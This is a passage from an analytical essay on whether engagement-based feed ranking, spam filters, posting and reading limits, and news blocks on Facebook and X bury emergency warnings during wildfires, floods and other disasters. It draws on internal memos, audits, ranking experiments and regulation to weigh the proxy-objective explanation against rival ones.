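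Zuckerberg resisted extending the change to other kinds of content. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented a plan to do so. She wrote afterward that he was open to testing it but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president, told CBS News that the memo was a "straightforward example of engagement and growth being at odds with these safety levers." That's a fair description of the response to the broader plan, but Facebook had accepted the change for health posts.

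Limiting it to civic and health content left a gap, because a classifier has to recognize a post's subject before the change applies. A post reading "They're letting people back over the bridge" may not look like either. In a later internal proposal, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, staff wrote that the classifier for civic content missed a lot in many of the countries most at risk of violence. They planned a one-month test there of three changes that don't depend on a post's subject:

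- slowing posts that move quickly from one reshare to the next
- demoting reshares of reshares
- dropping the downstream prediction for all content

The staff had good evidence for such measures against inflammatory posts, and Facebook had already used the second one in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. In a fire, however, the first two could also limit the spread of warnings. If the county posted an evacuation order, a neighbor shared it and the neighbor's cousin shared it again, Facebook would demote the cousin's post because it was a reshare of a reshare. If the order was spreading fast, Facebook would also slow it down. A platform that uses these measures in a natural disaster should exempt posts that began with an official account. The planned test would at least have tracked what Facebook called "Essential Content" along with misinformation and engagement.

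### Temporary changes around the 2020 election

Facebook made its best-known temporary changes to the feed around the 2020 US presidential election. The 63 "break-glass" measures were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a Meta dataset of links that users had shared at least 100 times. They counted views of articles from over a thousand outlets and sorted the outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period from election day, November 3, to March 8, 2021.

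The timing suggests that the measures worked, although the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the 63 changes, and the exact start dates of most changes aren't public. What people wanted to read may also have changed after the vote. The researchers suspect that a surge of false claims about the election partly hid the measures' effect. If so, the effect was larger than the 24%.

The drop also makes the results of the Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues harder to interpret. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, and 51 of its 91 days came after the change. It found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary measures may account for a considerable part of the difference.

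The measures probably don't account for the whole difference between the two feeds. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, that feed would have contained about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. To explain the whole difference, the measures would have had to cut the number by about 41%. This is only a rough check, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted every post by a user with at least two reports, while Bagchi and colleagues rated the outlets behind the links.

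Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published both papers, that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the original project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. The original researchers replied that their results apply to the ranking in use at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

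The measures didn't last. Facebook had reversed a boost for authoritative news by December 16, 2020, according to a New York Times report cited in *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a dossier by the campaign group Accountable Tech. Nieman Lab reports that many of the measures had ended before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6. The shift in views lasted until March, so some may have stayed in place longer. In 2022 Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's civic integrity team, complained that Meta's plans for that year's elections didn't mention temporary ranking changes.

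An election is much easier to prepare for than a wildfire because its date is known in advance. Facebook's measures also relied on existing judgments about which publishers were trustworthy. A county fire office with 900 followers may have no rating, so a company that wanted to boost it would need a list of local agencies before the fire started, and someone on call to turn the boost on.

Demotion can also stop working without users knowing. For six months, a bug kept Facebook's feed from properly demoting dubious content, including debunked misinformation, and raised that content's views by up to 30%, according to Search Engine Land. During any flood in those months, this safeguard would have been only partly working.

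### The spam filter and the wildfire posts

A spam filter that wrongly removes a post does more damage than a low rank because nobody can scroll down to a removed post. Most of the wildfire posts that Facebook removed in 2024 contained links, including some to Cal Fire, the US Forest Service and sheriff's departments. Many also had links or screenshots from Watch Duty. Disaster groups told the Washington Post that something had changed on the platform in June.

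During a fire, volunteers post the same few links over and over in several groups within minutes, and a filter could mistake this for spam. In its notices, Facebook accused people of trying to get likes, follows or views "in a misleading way." The company said only that it was investigating and working quickly to fix the problem, so we don't know whether repetition triggered the filter.

The removals also discouraged people from posting. Angela Oakley, an American Red Cross manager who lost several posts during Hurricane Debby, said she had stopped sharing valuable information in emergencies because she feared losing her page. The Bend Bulletin reprint reports that she and about ten others had contested Facebook's decisions and heard nothing back. Chase Wink, who runs a fire page in Lake County, had about 30 posts removed in a month. An audit that counted removed posts like his would miss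 the information that Oakley decided not to share.

Facebook could have exempted posts that link only to websites on a list of official sources. Spammers might try to exploit the exemption, but they would gain little from a post that links only to the sheriff's evacuation map. For links to Watch Duty or a volunteer's map, having a human reviewer on call during declared emergencies would be safer than a blanket exemption.

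Filters aimed at false claims can have the same side effect. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues compared trends before and after Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation during the pandemic. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content but also pro-vaccine content, and overall engagement with anti-vaccine content didn't fall.

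### X's posting and reading limits

In the spring of 2023, Twitter ended most free access for software that posts automatically and capped what remained at 1,500 posts a month, or about 50 a day. The National Weather Service used such software to post warnings as soon as it issued them. Fifty posts a day is too few for an account covering a large tornado outbreak. The agency warned that preparing posts by hand would take forecasters minutes, and its tsunami account announced that it could no longer post every alert. In early May, Twitter restored free access for government accounts that post weather alerts and other emergency notices.

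A second limit followed on July 1. Elon Musk announced that unpaid accounts could read only 600 posts a day, then raised the figure to 1,000 within hours. He described the limit as a temporary measure against companies copying the site's data. Forecasters post on the site but also read reports of hail and flooding there, and some Weather Service offices told followers that they could no longer see all the reports sent to them. Residents who kept refreshing their feeds during a storm could hit the limit while they still needed updates.

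Neither limit involved predicted engagement, and a chronological feed would have been just as empty. The posting limit delayed or blocked warnings for everyone who relied on the account, while the reading limit cut off the heaviest readers first.

### News blocks in Australia and Canada

Facebook blocked news in Australia on February 18, 2021, in a dispute over a proposed law that would make it pay publishers. The block also wiped the pages of the Bureau of Meteorology, several state health departments and Western Australia's fire and emergency service. At the time, Australia was about to begin vaccinating people against Covid-19. Facebook restored the government pages, saying it had blocked them by mistake. It ended the news block about a week later, after the government agreed to change the bill. A company about to block a whole category of pages should first check the block against a list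 of emergency agencies.

The block in Canada began in August 2023, after Parliament passed a similar law, the Online News Act. Meta removed news outlets' posts and links from Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users but did not block official agencies. Two weeks later, a wildfire forced nearly 20,000 people to leave Yellowknife in the Northwest Territories. Residents could read the city's posts on Facebook, but they couldn't share a link to a CBC story about which highway was open. Some posted screenshots instead, which don't update when the story changes.

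Meta answered critics by pointing to official sources and to Safety Check, its tool for telling friends that you're safe. These help people who follow the right agency or have friends on Facebook. But local newsrooms often combine orders from several agencies, question officials and correct mistakes, and neither official sources nor Safety Check does all that. We don't know how many people missed information they needed, though some surely got the same stories from radio or directly from news sites.

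Facebook has also made news harder to see without blocking it. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), the company changed its ranking many times to give less priority to news and to "civic" content about elections, politics and social issues. Such a policy could bury local reporting on an evacuation unless Facebook makes an exception for emergencies.

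### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, contains two provisions for crises. One of them, Article 36, lets the European Commission act when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures and report back. Each company chooses its own measures. The order can last three months and be extended once, by up to three more.

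This power would suit a pandemic better than a fire. A fire that threatens one Greek town probably wouldn't count as a threat to a significant part of the Union, and it could be out before the board met. A company could also argue that merely ranking a warning low doesn't contribute to the danger.

Article 48 is more directly relevant because it covers crisis protocols that the Commission can draw up with platforms in advance, which may include prominently displaying information from public authorities. These protocols are voluntary, whereas European telecoms law requires mobile networks to transmit alerts to people in the affected area where a country has a public warning system.

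In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom proposed crisis protocols in June 2025 and planned to make final decisions in 2026. Certain platforms would have to prepare an internal plan, review their response after each crisis and, if they are large, give the police a dedicated way to contact them. The proposal followed the riots of summer 2024 and is meant to stop surges of illegal content and content that harms children. A mistaken post saying that a flooded road is open falls into neither category, and the proposal wouldn't require a platform to rank a flood warning above it.

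A narrower duty might do more good. Regulators could require large platforms to keep a verified list of emergency agencies, exempt those agencies from spam filters and posting limits, and have someone available at any hour to restore a blocked account. Nobody would have to decide which posts are true, and these measures would have prevented several of the failures described above.

### Objections to boosting official posts

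Officials sometimes get things wrong, and an override spreads their mistakes to more people. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. If platforms had automatically pinned the alert to the top of every feed in the state, people would have been more likely to believe it. But the same mechanism could have delivered the correction as soon as the agency knew about the mistake. Any boost should therefore give a correction at least as much reach as the original alert.

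Official advice can also be wrong for weeks. In February 2020 the US surgeon general urged the public to stop buying masks, and by early April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was recommending cloth face coverings. A system that promoted official guidance and demoted everything that contradicted it would have buried good advice in March. It's safer to boost the official post without demoting others.

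Political misuse is a more serious worry. In a disclosed internal note, a Facebook employee wrote that policy staff had influenced decisions to exempt publishers from misinformation penalties because the publishers were "sensitive" or likely to retaliate. The employee said the same staff usually reviewed significant changes to the ranking. If politicians can influence penalties, they may also influence which accounts get a boost. A governor up for reelection could use an emergency boost to praise the state's response, or a health ministry could use one to deny an outbreak.

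Limiting the boost by content and time would remove much of a government's temptation to use it for publicity. The boost could apply only to messages that state a hazard, an area, an instruction and an expiration time. The Common Alerting Protocol already has fields for all four. A message like "Our firefighters are winning" would not qualify. A government could still issue a false warning, but the platform could publish a record of every boosted message for journalists to check.

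People may also stop paying attention if they get too many alerts. Suppose a county has 20 fires in a season and each one threatens one resident in 50. If the platform boosts every warning countywide, the average resident gets 20 alerts, of which 0.4 concern their own home. If it boosts each warning only in an area twice the size of the danger zone, the average resident gets 0.8 alerts, half of them about their own home. Targeting the smaller area requires accurate location data, and it leaves out the daughter in Chicago unless she can sign up for alerts about her parents' address.

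## Whether the cause is a badly chosen objective

A company that pins an evacuation order to the top of a feed has judged that its ordinary ranking might put the order too low. A common explanation for such a low ranking is that the system is designed to maximize the wrong thing. Platforms can't directly measure how much a post is worth to someone, so they rank mostly by predicted engagement. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what its designers or users want.

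The misalignment hypothesis applies this idea to emergencies. On ordinary days, the posts that people like, share and reply to are roughly the ones they are glad to have seen. When a fire starts, an evacuation order can become the most valuable post in a threatened resident's feed within minutes, but its predicted engagement rises too slowly or too little, so the feed keeps ranking other posts above it even though the software is working as designed.

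The hypothesis could be wrong about warnings even if engagement is usually a poor proxy for value. People share warnings heavily during disasters, so engagement might track value more closely in an emergency. Whether a feed buries the evacuation order depends on how fast the order's predicted engagement rises compared with that of other posts about the fire.

### Wrong predictions and wrong goals

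Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Suppose that posts with more replies are usually more interesting. If a platform picks the 35 posts with the most predicted replies out of 3,000, it will pick many that attract replies for some other reason, such as an insult. This can happen whether or not there is an emergency.

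Distribution shift means that a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. Suppose a model trains on the last 30 days of reactions in a county. An hour after a fire starts, only about 0.14% of that period comes from during the fire. The fire department's earlier posts about smoke detectors drew almost no reactions, so the model may predict almost none for its evacuation order.

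A wrong prediction and a wrong goal need different remedies. If the model underestimates how many people will share an emergency order, new reactions will correct the estimate and the order should climb the feed. But if the model correctly predicts that residents will read the order for three seconds and leave, the goal is the problem, and better predictions won't help. An auditor could distinguish the two by recording the order's position and reactions every few minutes, but no published audit seems to have done this in a disaster.

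### How an average hides the people in danger

A company might miss the problem even if it stopped relying on engagement and asked people what they thought of their feeds. Suppose it tests a new ranking on a million users, 2,000 of whom live in an evacuation zone, and asks whether the feed was worth their time. These are invented shares of people who say yes:

| Group | Old ranking | New ranking |
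|---|---|---|
| 998,000 people outside the zone | 70% | 71% |
| 2,000 people inside the zone | 70% | 20% |
| Everyone | 70% | 70.9% |

The company would see overall satisfaction rise by 0.9 points and would probably launch the new ranking, even though satisfaction in the zone fell by 50 points. Even if nobody in the zone had been satisfied, the overall figure would still round to 70.9%.

A better measure is not enough if the company averages it over everyone. Someone outside the zone who gets a duller feed loses very little, while a resident who misses the order could die. The company would have to report results for people in danger separately, which requires knowing who they are.

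### Replies and users' values on X

There is good evidence that, at least on X, what people engage with differs from what they say they care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the Stanford study that found X amplifying posts at odds with users' stated values. The researchers collected the 715 users' feeds in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They scored people and posts on the same 19 values, which come from a standard psychological scale and range from humility to hedonism.

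Posts from the accounts people followed generally matched their values. But the values in the posts that X amplified correlated negatively with the user's own. The researchers trace this to replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media. People mostly liked posts they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values.

Twitter's 2023 weights suggest how replies could matter so much when they made up only 6.8% of interactions. If the other 93.2% had all been likes, replies would have contributed about 66% of the combined score (6.8 × 13.5, compared with 93.2 × 0.5 for likes). Under the August 2026 weights, they would contribute about 42%. These estimates are rough because the formula uses predictions instead of counts, and X may have used different weights in 2024.

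In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers report that the misalignment was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Their evidence indicates that Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content overall. Either way, the same ranking system gave two groups different results, so the objective can't be the only cause. During a fire, a resident who argues online might get a worse feed than a neighbor who doesn't.

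X's ranking tended to favor posts that stressed tradition, obedience to rules or a secure society, and to push down posts about caring for others, reliability or the environment. This does not show that X would amplify evacuation orders. A post about keeping society safe may be a demand for tougher policing, while a neighbor's offer of a ride to the shelter is about looking after people. Even someone who cares little about safety in general needs to know that the fire is two streets away.

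Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes the feed as drifting further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, but the study was observational and covered one short period, so it doesn't establish that trend.

### People who want reliable news but tap on something else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied a similar conflict in news. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them based on what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave reliable sources significantly more coins but didn't engage with them significantly more.

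The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers excluded anyone whose wishes and behavior matched, so the study can't show how common a gap between the two is. Only four of the 38 people the researchers seem to have checked lacked a gap, but the criterion was easy to meet. A person counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news and gave that kind of post one coin or less, when an even split would have given each post 1.25 coins.

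In interviews, the 20 participants chose and ordered posts from a set of 15 to make an ideal feed for a fictional user. Their feeds resembled a feed ranked by total engagement less than random feeds did. The participants put more trustworthy sources at the top and kept about as wide a mix of political views. But people may choose more responsibly for a fictional user, with a researcher watching, than they would for themselves. The engagement-ranked feed also wasn't personalized, so it was cruder than anything Facebook would show.

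One participant liked a single conspiracy theory post and then got many similar ones. In an emergency, a resident who opens a rumor about a burst dam to check whether it's true could likewise get more rumors like it.

### Rival explanations

A resident can miss a warning for reasons that have little to do with the ranking objective. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
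|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Warnings rank lower under engagement-based ranking than under another ranking of the same posts |
| Audience demand | Rumors draw more reactions even in chronological feeds |
| Weak or sparse official posting | Few current warnings in any feed |
| Distrust of agencies | People see warnings but dismiss them |
| Owners' decisions and paid promotion | Visibility shifts when a policy changes, or rises for accounts that pay |
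| Moderation cuts | False posts increase in every kind of feed after the cuts |

The cleanest way to test whether the objective is the cause is to change it and nothing else. William Brady and colleagues did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of extreme users.

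Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Because all three groups used the same site, with the same owner and moderators, the difference is strong evidence that the objective changes what people see.

We'd also expect the larger gap after the election if a major event made engagement a worse proxy. However, Bluesky's users lean left and many had just seen their candidate lose, so they may have wanted more political posts. The reported results concern outrage and toxicity, not whether posts were useful to the people who saw them.

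#### Audience demand

The best evidence for audience demand comes from *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025), which analyzed nearly 11 million posts with news links on seven platforms, mostly from January 2024. It compared each user's posts with one another, so differences in follower counts between users couldn't affect the result. Posts linking to the least reliable sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than posts linking to the most reliable ones. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts chronologically, so engagement-based ranking can't be the whole cause.

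But a 7% advantage is far too small to explain why Alex Jones got twelve times as many views as ten emergency agencies. Reliable news was also far more common and got more engagement in total. On X, the link between low quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the link between low quality and engagement, so the platform didn't turn all of the extra reactions into views. The study rates whole websites and leaves out Facebook, where much local emergency information circulates.

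Engagement may also be a poor guide to what the audience wants. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (2024) presents a game-theoretic model in which people who promote misinformation can choose tactics that get moderately inattentive readers to engage more with false stories than true ones. Higher engagement with false stories therefore doesn't necessarily mean that readers prefer them. A resident skimming posts while packing a car to evacuate is probably moderately attentive at best.

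People who avoid the news may still want information. In *How social media users get their news*, Stepnik and Gray (2026) followed Australian social media users over time and repeatedly saw self-described news avoiders learn of major events through memes, hot takes and comment threads. If the same happens in a flood, a joke about sandbags might be how a news avoider first learns that something is wrong, and an auditor who counted the joke as a distraction would miss its value as a warning.

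Some researchers put much more weight on user choice than on algorithms when explaining what people watch. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a finding that only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. This is a good reason not to blame recommendations for all the extreme videos people watch, but it doesn't show that a flood warning would rank well. User choice also doesn't explain why residents failed to act on a warning they never saw.

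#### Sparse posting and distrust

A feed or search engine can't show a warning that nobody posted. When the 2025 floods came, the NSW Rural Fire Service had not posted on its X account since 2021, and after Hurricane Helene a North Carolina county relied on its transit director to keep residents informed. These cases fit the explanation that official posting was too weak or sparse, but they don't rule out a ranking problem for the warnings that agencies did post.

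People who distrust an agency can ignore its warning even when it ranks first. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* lists collapsing trust in institutions, including public health agencies, as part of a wider crisis, and reports that 20% of Americans think vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. Better placement may do little for someone who holds that view. Distrust can also affect ranking. If people who dislike an agency keep marking its posts "not interested," a model will probably show them fewer of its warnings, including those about floods.

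In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) used two large panels of Americans, one from the 2020 election and one from the Covid-19 pandemic, along with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram wasn't associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is some of the best evidence from a real emergency against blaming social media for false beliefs.

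*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) suggests that ranking can still matter. In a controlled laboratory experiment with about 1,500 people, simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked affected what participants came to believe. This is compatible with Garrett's result, because Garrett measured use of a platform and the experiment changed the ranking. Neither result shows whether a feed delivers an evacuation order in time, which is a separate question from whether people's beliefs are accurate.

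#### Owners and moderators

The sharpest fall in news on Facebook looks like the result of a decision by the company. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* tracked 40 news organizations and 21 other pages. Reactions to news fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose. The supply of news, the number of Facebook users and interest in news didn't explain the drop. After Facebook changed course in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources.

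Reactions measure views only indirectly, but audience demand doesn't easily explain the timing. A system that only maximized engagement would probably not have cut news so sharply while people were still interested in it. The owner's policy seems to have changed what people saw, and it could have reduced the reach of local disaster reporting as well as political news.

The evidence that paid promotion is a cause is weaker. In the February 2023 Twitter data, ranking did not detectably increase the number of viewers for accounts that had bought verification.

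None of these studies isolates the effect of cutting moderation. Integrity Institute's *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, which followed platforms around the US midterms, reports that the amplification of misinformation can rise around critical events and fall if platforms change their design. The fall in views of untrustworthy news after Meta's emergency measures in 2020 fits this. Facebook's wildfire removals were a case of mistaken moderation rather than too little moderation, but a company that cuts its human reviewers could plausibly leave more false posts up and also take longer to restore wrongly removed warnings.

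A badly chosen objective could demote or delay warnings and help rumors outnumber them. It can't explain why a spam filter removed a link to the sheriff's map, or why an agency waited an hour to post.

### How ranking might change what people post

Most audits compare two ways of ordering the same posts. In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that this misses a second effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. This could explain why experiments that alter feeds for a few months, such as those on Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023, find mixed effects on opinions even if ranking does serious damage over time.

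If Clementson is right, comparing ranked and chronological feeds understates the harm. Suppose rumors made up 5% of posts about fires until ranking, by rewarding dramatic posts for years, raised their share to 10%. Auditors might then find that rumors make up 10% of both feeds and conclude that ranking doesn't amplify them, although it has doubled their share in each.

That is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement, but related research makes it more plausible. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) write that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts win positive feedback, even when inaccurate. They propose adding an incentive for accuracy, such as a way for readers to mark a post as trusted, and report that this can reduce misinformation without reducing engagement. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments,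 with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, that tested how ranking affects people's sense of what is normal to post.

In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This is weak evidence against Clementson, because the feed changed what participants saw, not the rewards they got for posting. Their own posts still went out to other Bluesky users, most of whom weren't in the experiment. Eight weeks may also be too short for habits to change.

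A platform could run a better test by randomly choosing which accounts get wider distribution for dramatic posts and which for accurate ones, then comparing what each group posts six months later. Outsiders could get weaker evidence by following accounts that post on both X and Mastodon and checking whether only their X posts change after X alters its ranking weights.

The effect could also reach emergency agencies. A county press officer who sees that photographs of flames get 40 times the views of road closure notices may start posting more of them. This would help if the captions included the evacuation zone, but it would be harmful if the photographs replaced the notices. An audit that counted only official posts would show no change in either case.

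### Alternatives that researchers have tested

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried ranking by values instead of engagement. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues also used. Users give each value a weight, and the system ranks posts by the combination:

score = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + … + weight₁₉ × value₁₉

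In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants compared unlabeled versions of their own X feed, one in its original order and one ranked by values. They could tell which was which, although this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If no posts tie, this means that the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

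The approach has a basic weakness in emergencies because the usefulness of an evacuation order depends almost entirely on the situation, whereas Schwartz, the psychologist whose scale it uses, defined values as principles that hold across situations. A user who gives safety a high weight might see crime stories all year, and the order might appear further down for users who give safety a low weight. The system would need another term for whether an official order currently covers the user's address.

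The diversified feed on Bluesky showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement-based feed, and its users reported enjoying the site more after the election. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says the feed reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement-based ranking usually overamplifies, without moderating controversial content. Northwestern's account adds that the researchers designed the feed to make toxic posts less likely and constructive ones more likely.

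Northwestern also says the feed downranked "super-posters." During a fire, this could bury safety updates, because the accounts that post most may include the fire department and volunteers listening to scanners. A platform using this method would need to exempt those accounts, or at least avoid counting a burst of emergency updates as a sign of extremism.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of alternatives so far, with a sample of 9,386 people. For up to six months around the 2024 election, the researchers used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in five groups, and left a sixth group's feeds alone. Across all five alternatives, hostility between parties fell slightly, with the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowing by about 1.5 points out of 100.

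One of the five comes closest to inserting official guidance. It added posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to each user's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced polarization but did not significantly increase news knowledge, and users reported somewhat worse experiences. So showing people reliable posts doesn't guarantee that they will learn from them. But an evacuation order for one's own street is much harder to ignore than a story about Congress, and the extension matched posts by topic, not by location.

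The experiment is also some evidence against the idea that platforms are expertly maximizing the wrong objective. If X's ranking had maximized the time people spent there, changing it should have reduced that time. Instead, use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2. X may have been aiming at something other than time, or it may have been pursuing its objective badly. Either way, a company may lose less by improving its rankings than it expects.

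None of these teams tested whether its ranking delivered emergency guidance. They mostly measured hostility, toxicity, knowledge or satisfaction, often on desktop computers, and a feed could improve on all four while still showing a tornado warning two hours late. Researchers could test this by replaying the posts from a past fire through each ranking and counting how many simulated residents would have seen a current evacuation order within ten minutes. A replay couldn't show how people would have reacted to the new ranking, but it would be safe and fairly cheap.

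### Feeds and other optimizers

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compare feeds with generative AI models, which are the subject of most recent debate about aligning AI with human values. Both can influence what people believe, and companies build both using measurable stand-ins for what people want. For chatbots, one stand-in is people's ratings of answers. Someone who rates an answer about escape routes when there is no fire may reward it for being clear and confident without knowing whether the routes would be open during one.

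Other systems have the same problem with averages. A navigation app that minimizes travel time could serve nearly every driver well but send a few down a road that is empty because of a fire, and its average travel time would barely change. A company that tests such a system on ordinary days would need a separate test for the rare conditions in which mistakes do the most harm.

Other lessons apply less well to chatbots. X's ranking goal is largely a short list of weights, and the company can change one overnight. Developers can't adjust a chatbot's behavior as precisely, because much of it comes from training. A chatbot can also write a false all-clear itself, as Grok did during the tsunami warning for Hawaii, whereas a feed chooses among posts that people have written. That error doesn't show that Grok was pursuing the wrong objective.

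Feeds are an appealing example for people who worry about misaligned AI because billions of people use them and the proxy is easy to understand. Experiments that changed the ranking and measured the result support using this example for outrage and political hostility. The effect on evacuation orders is still mostly inferred, and anyone who cites it should say so.
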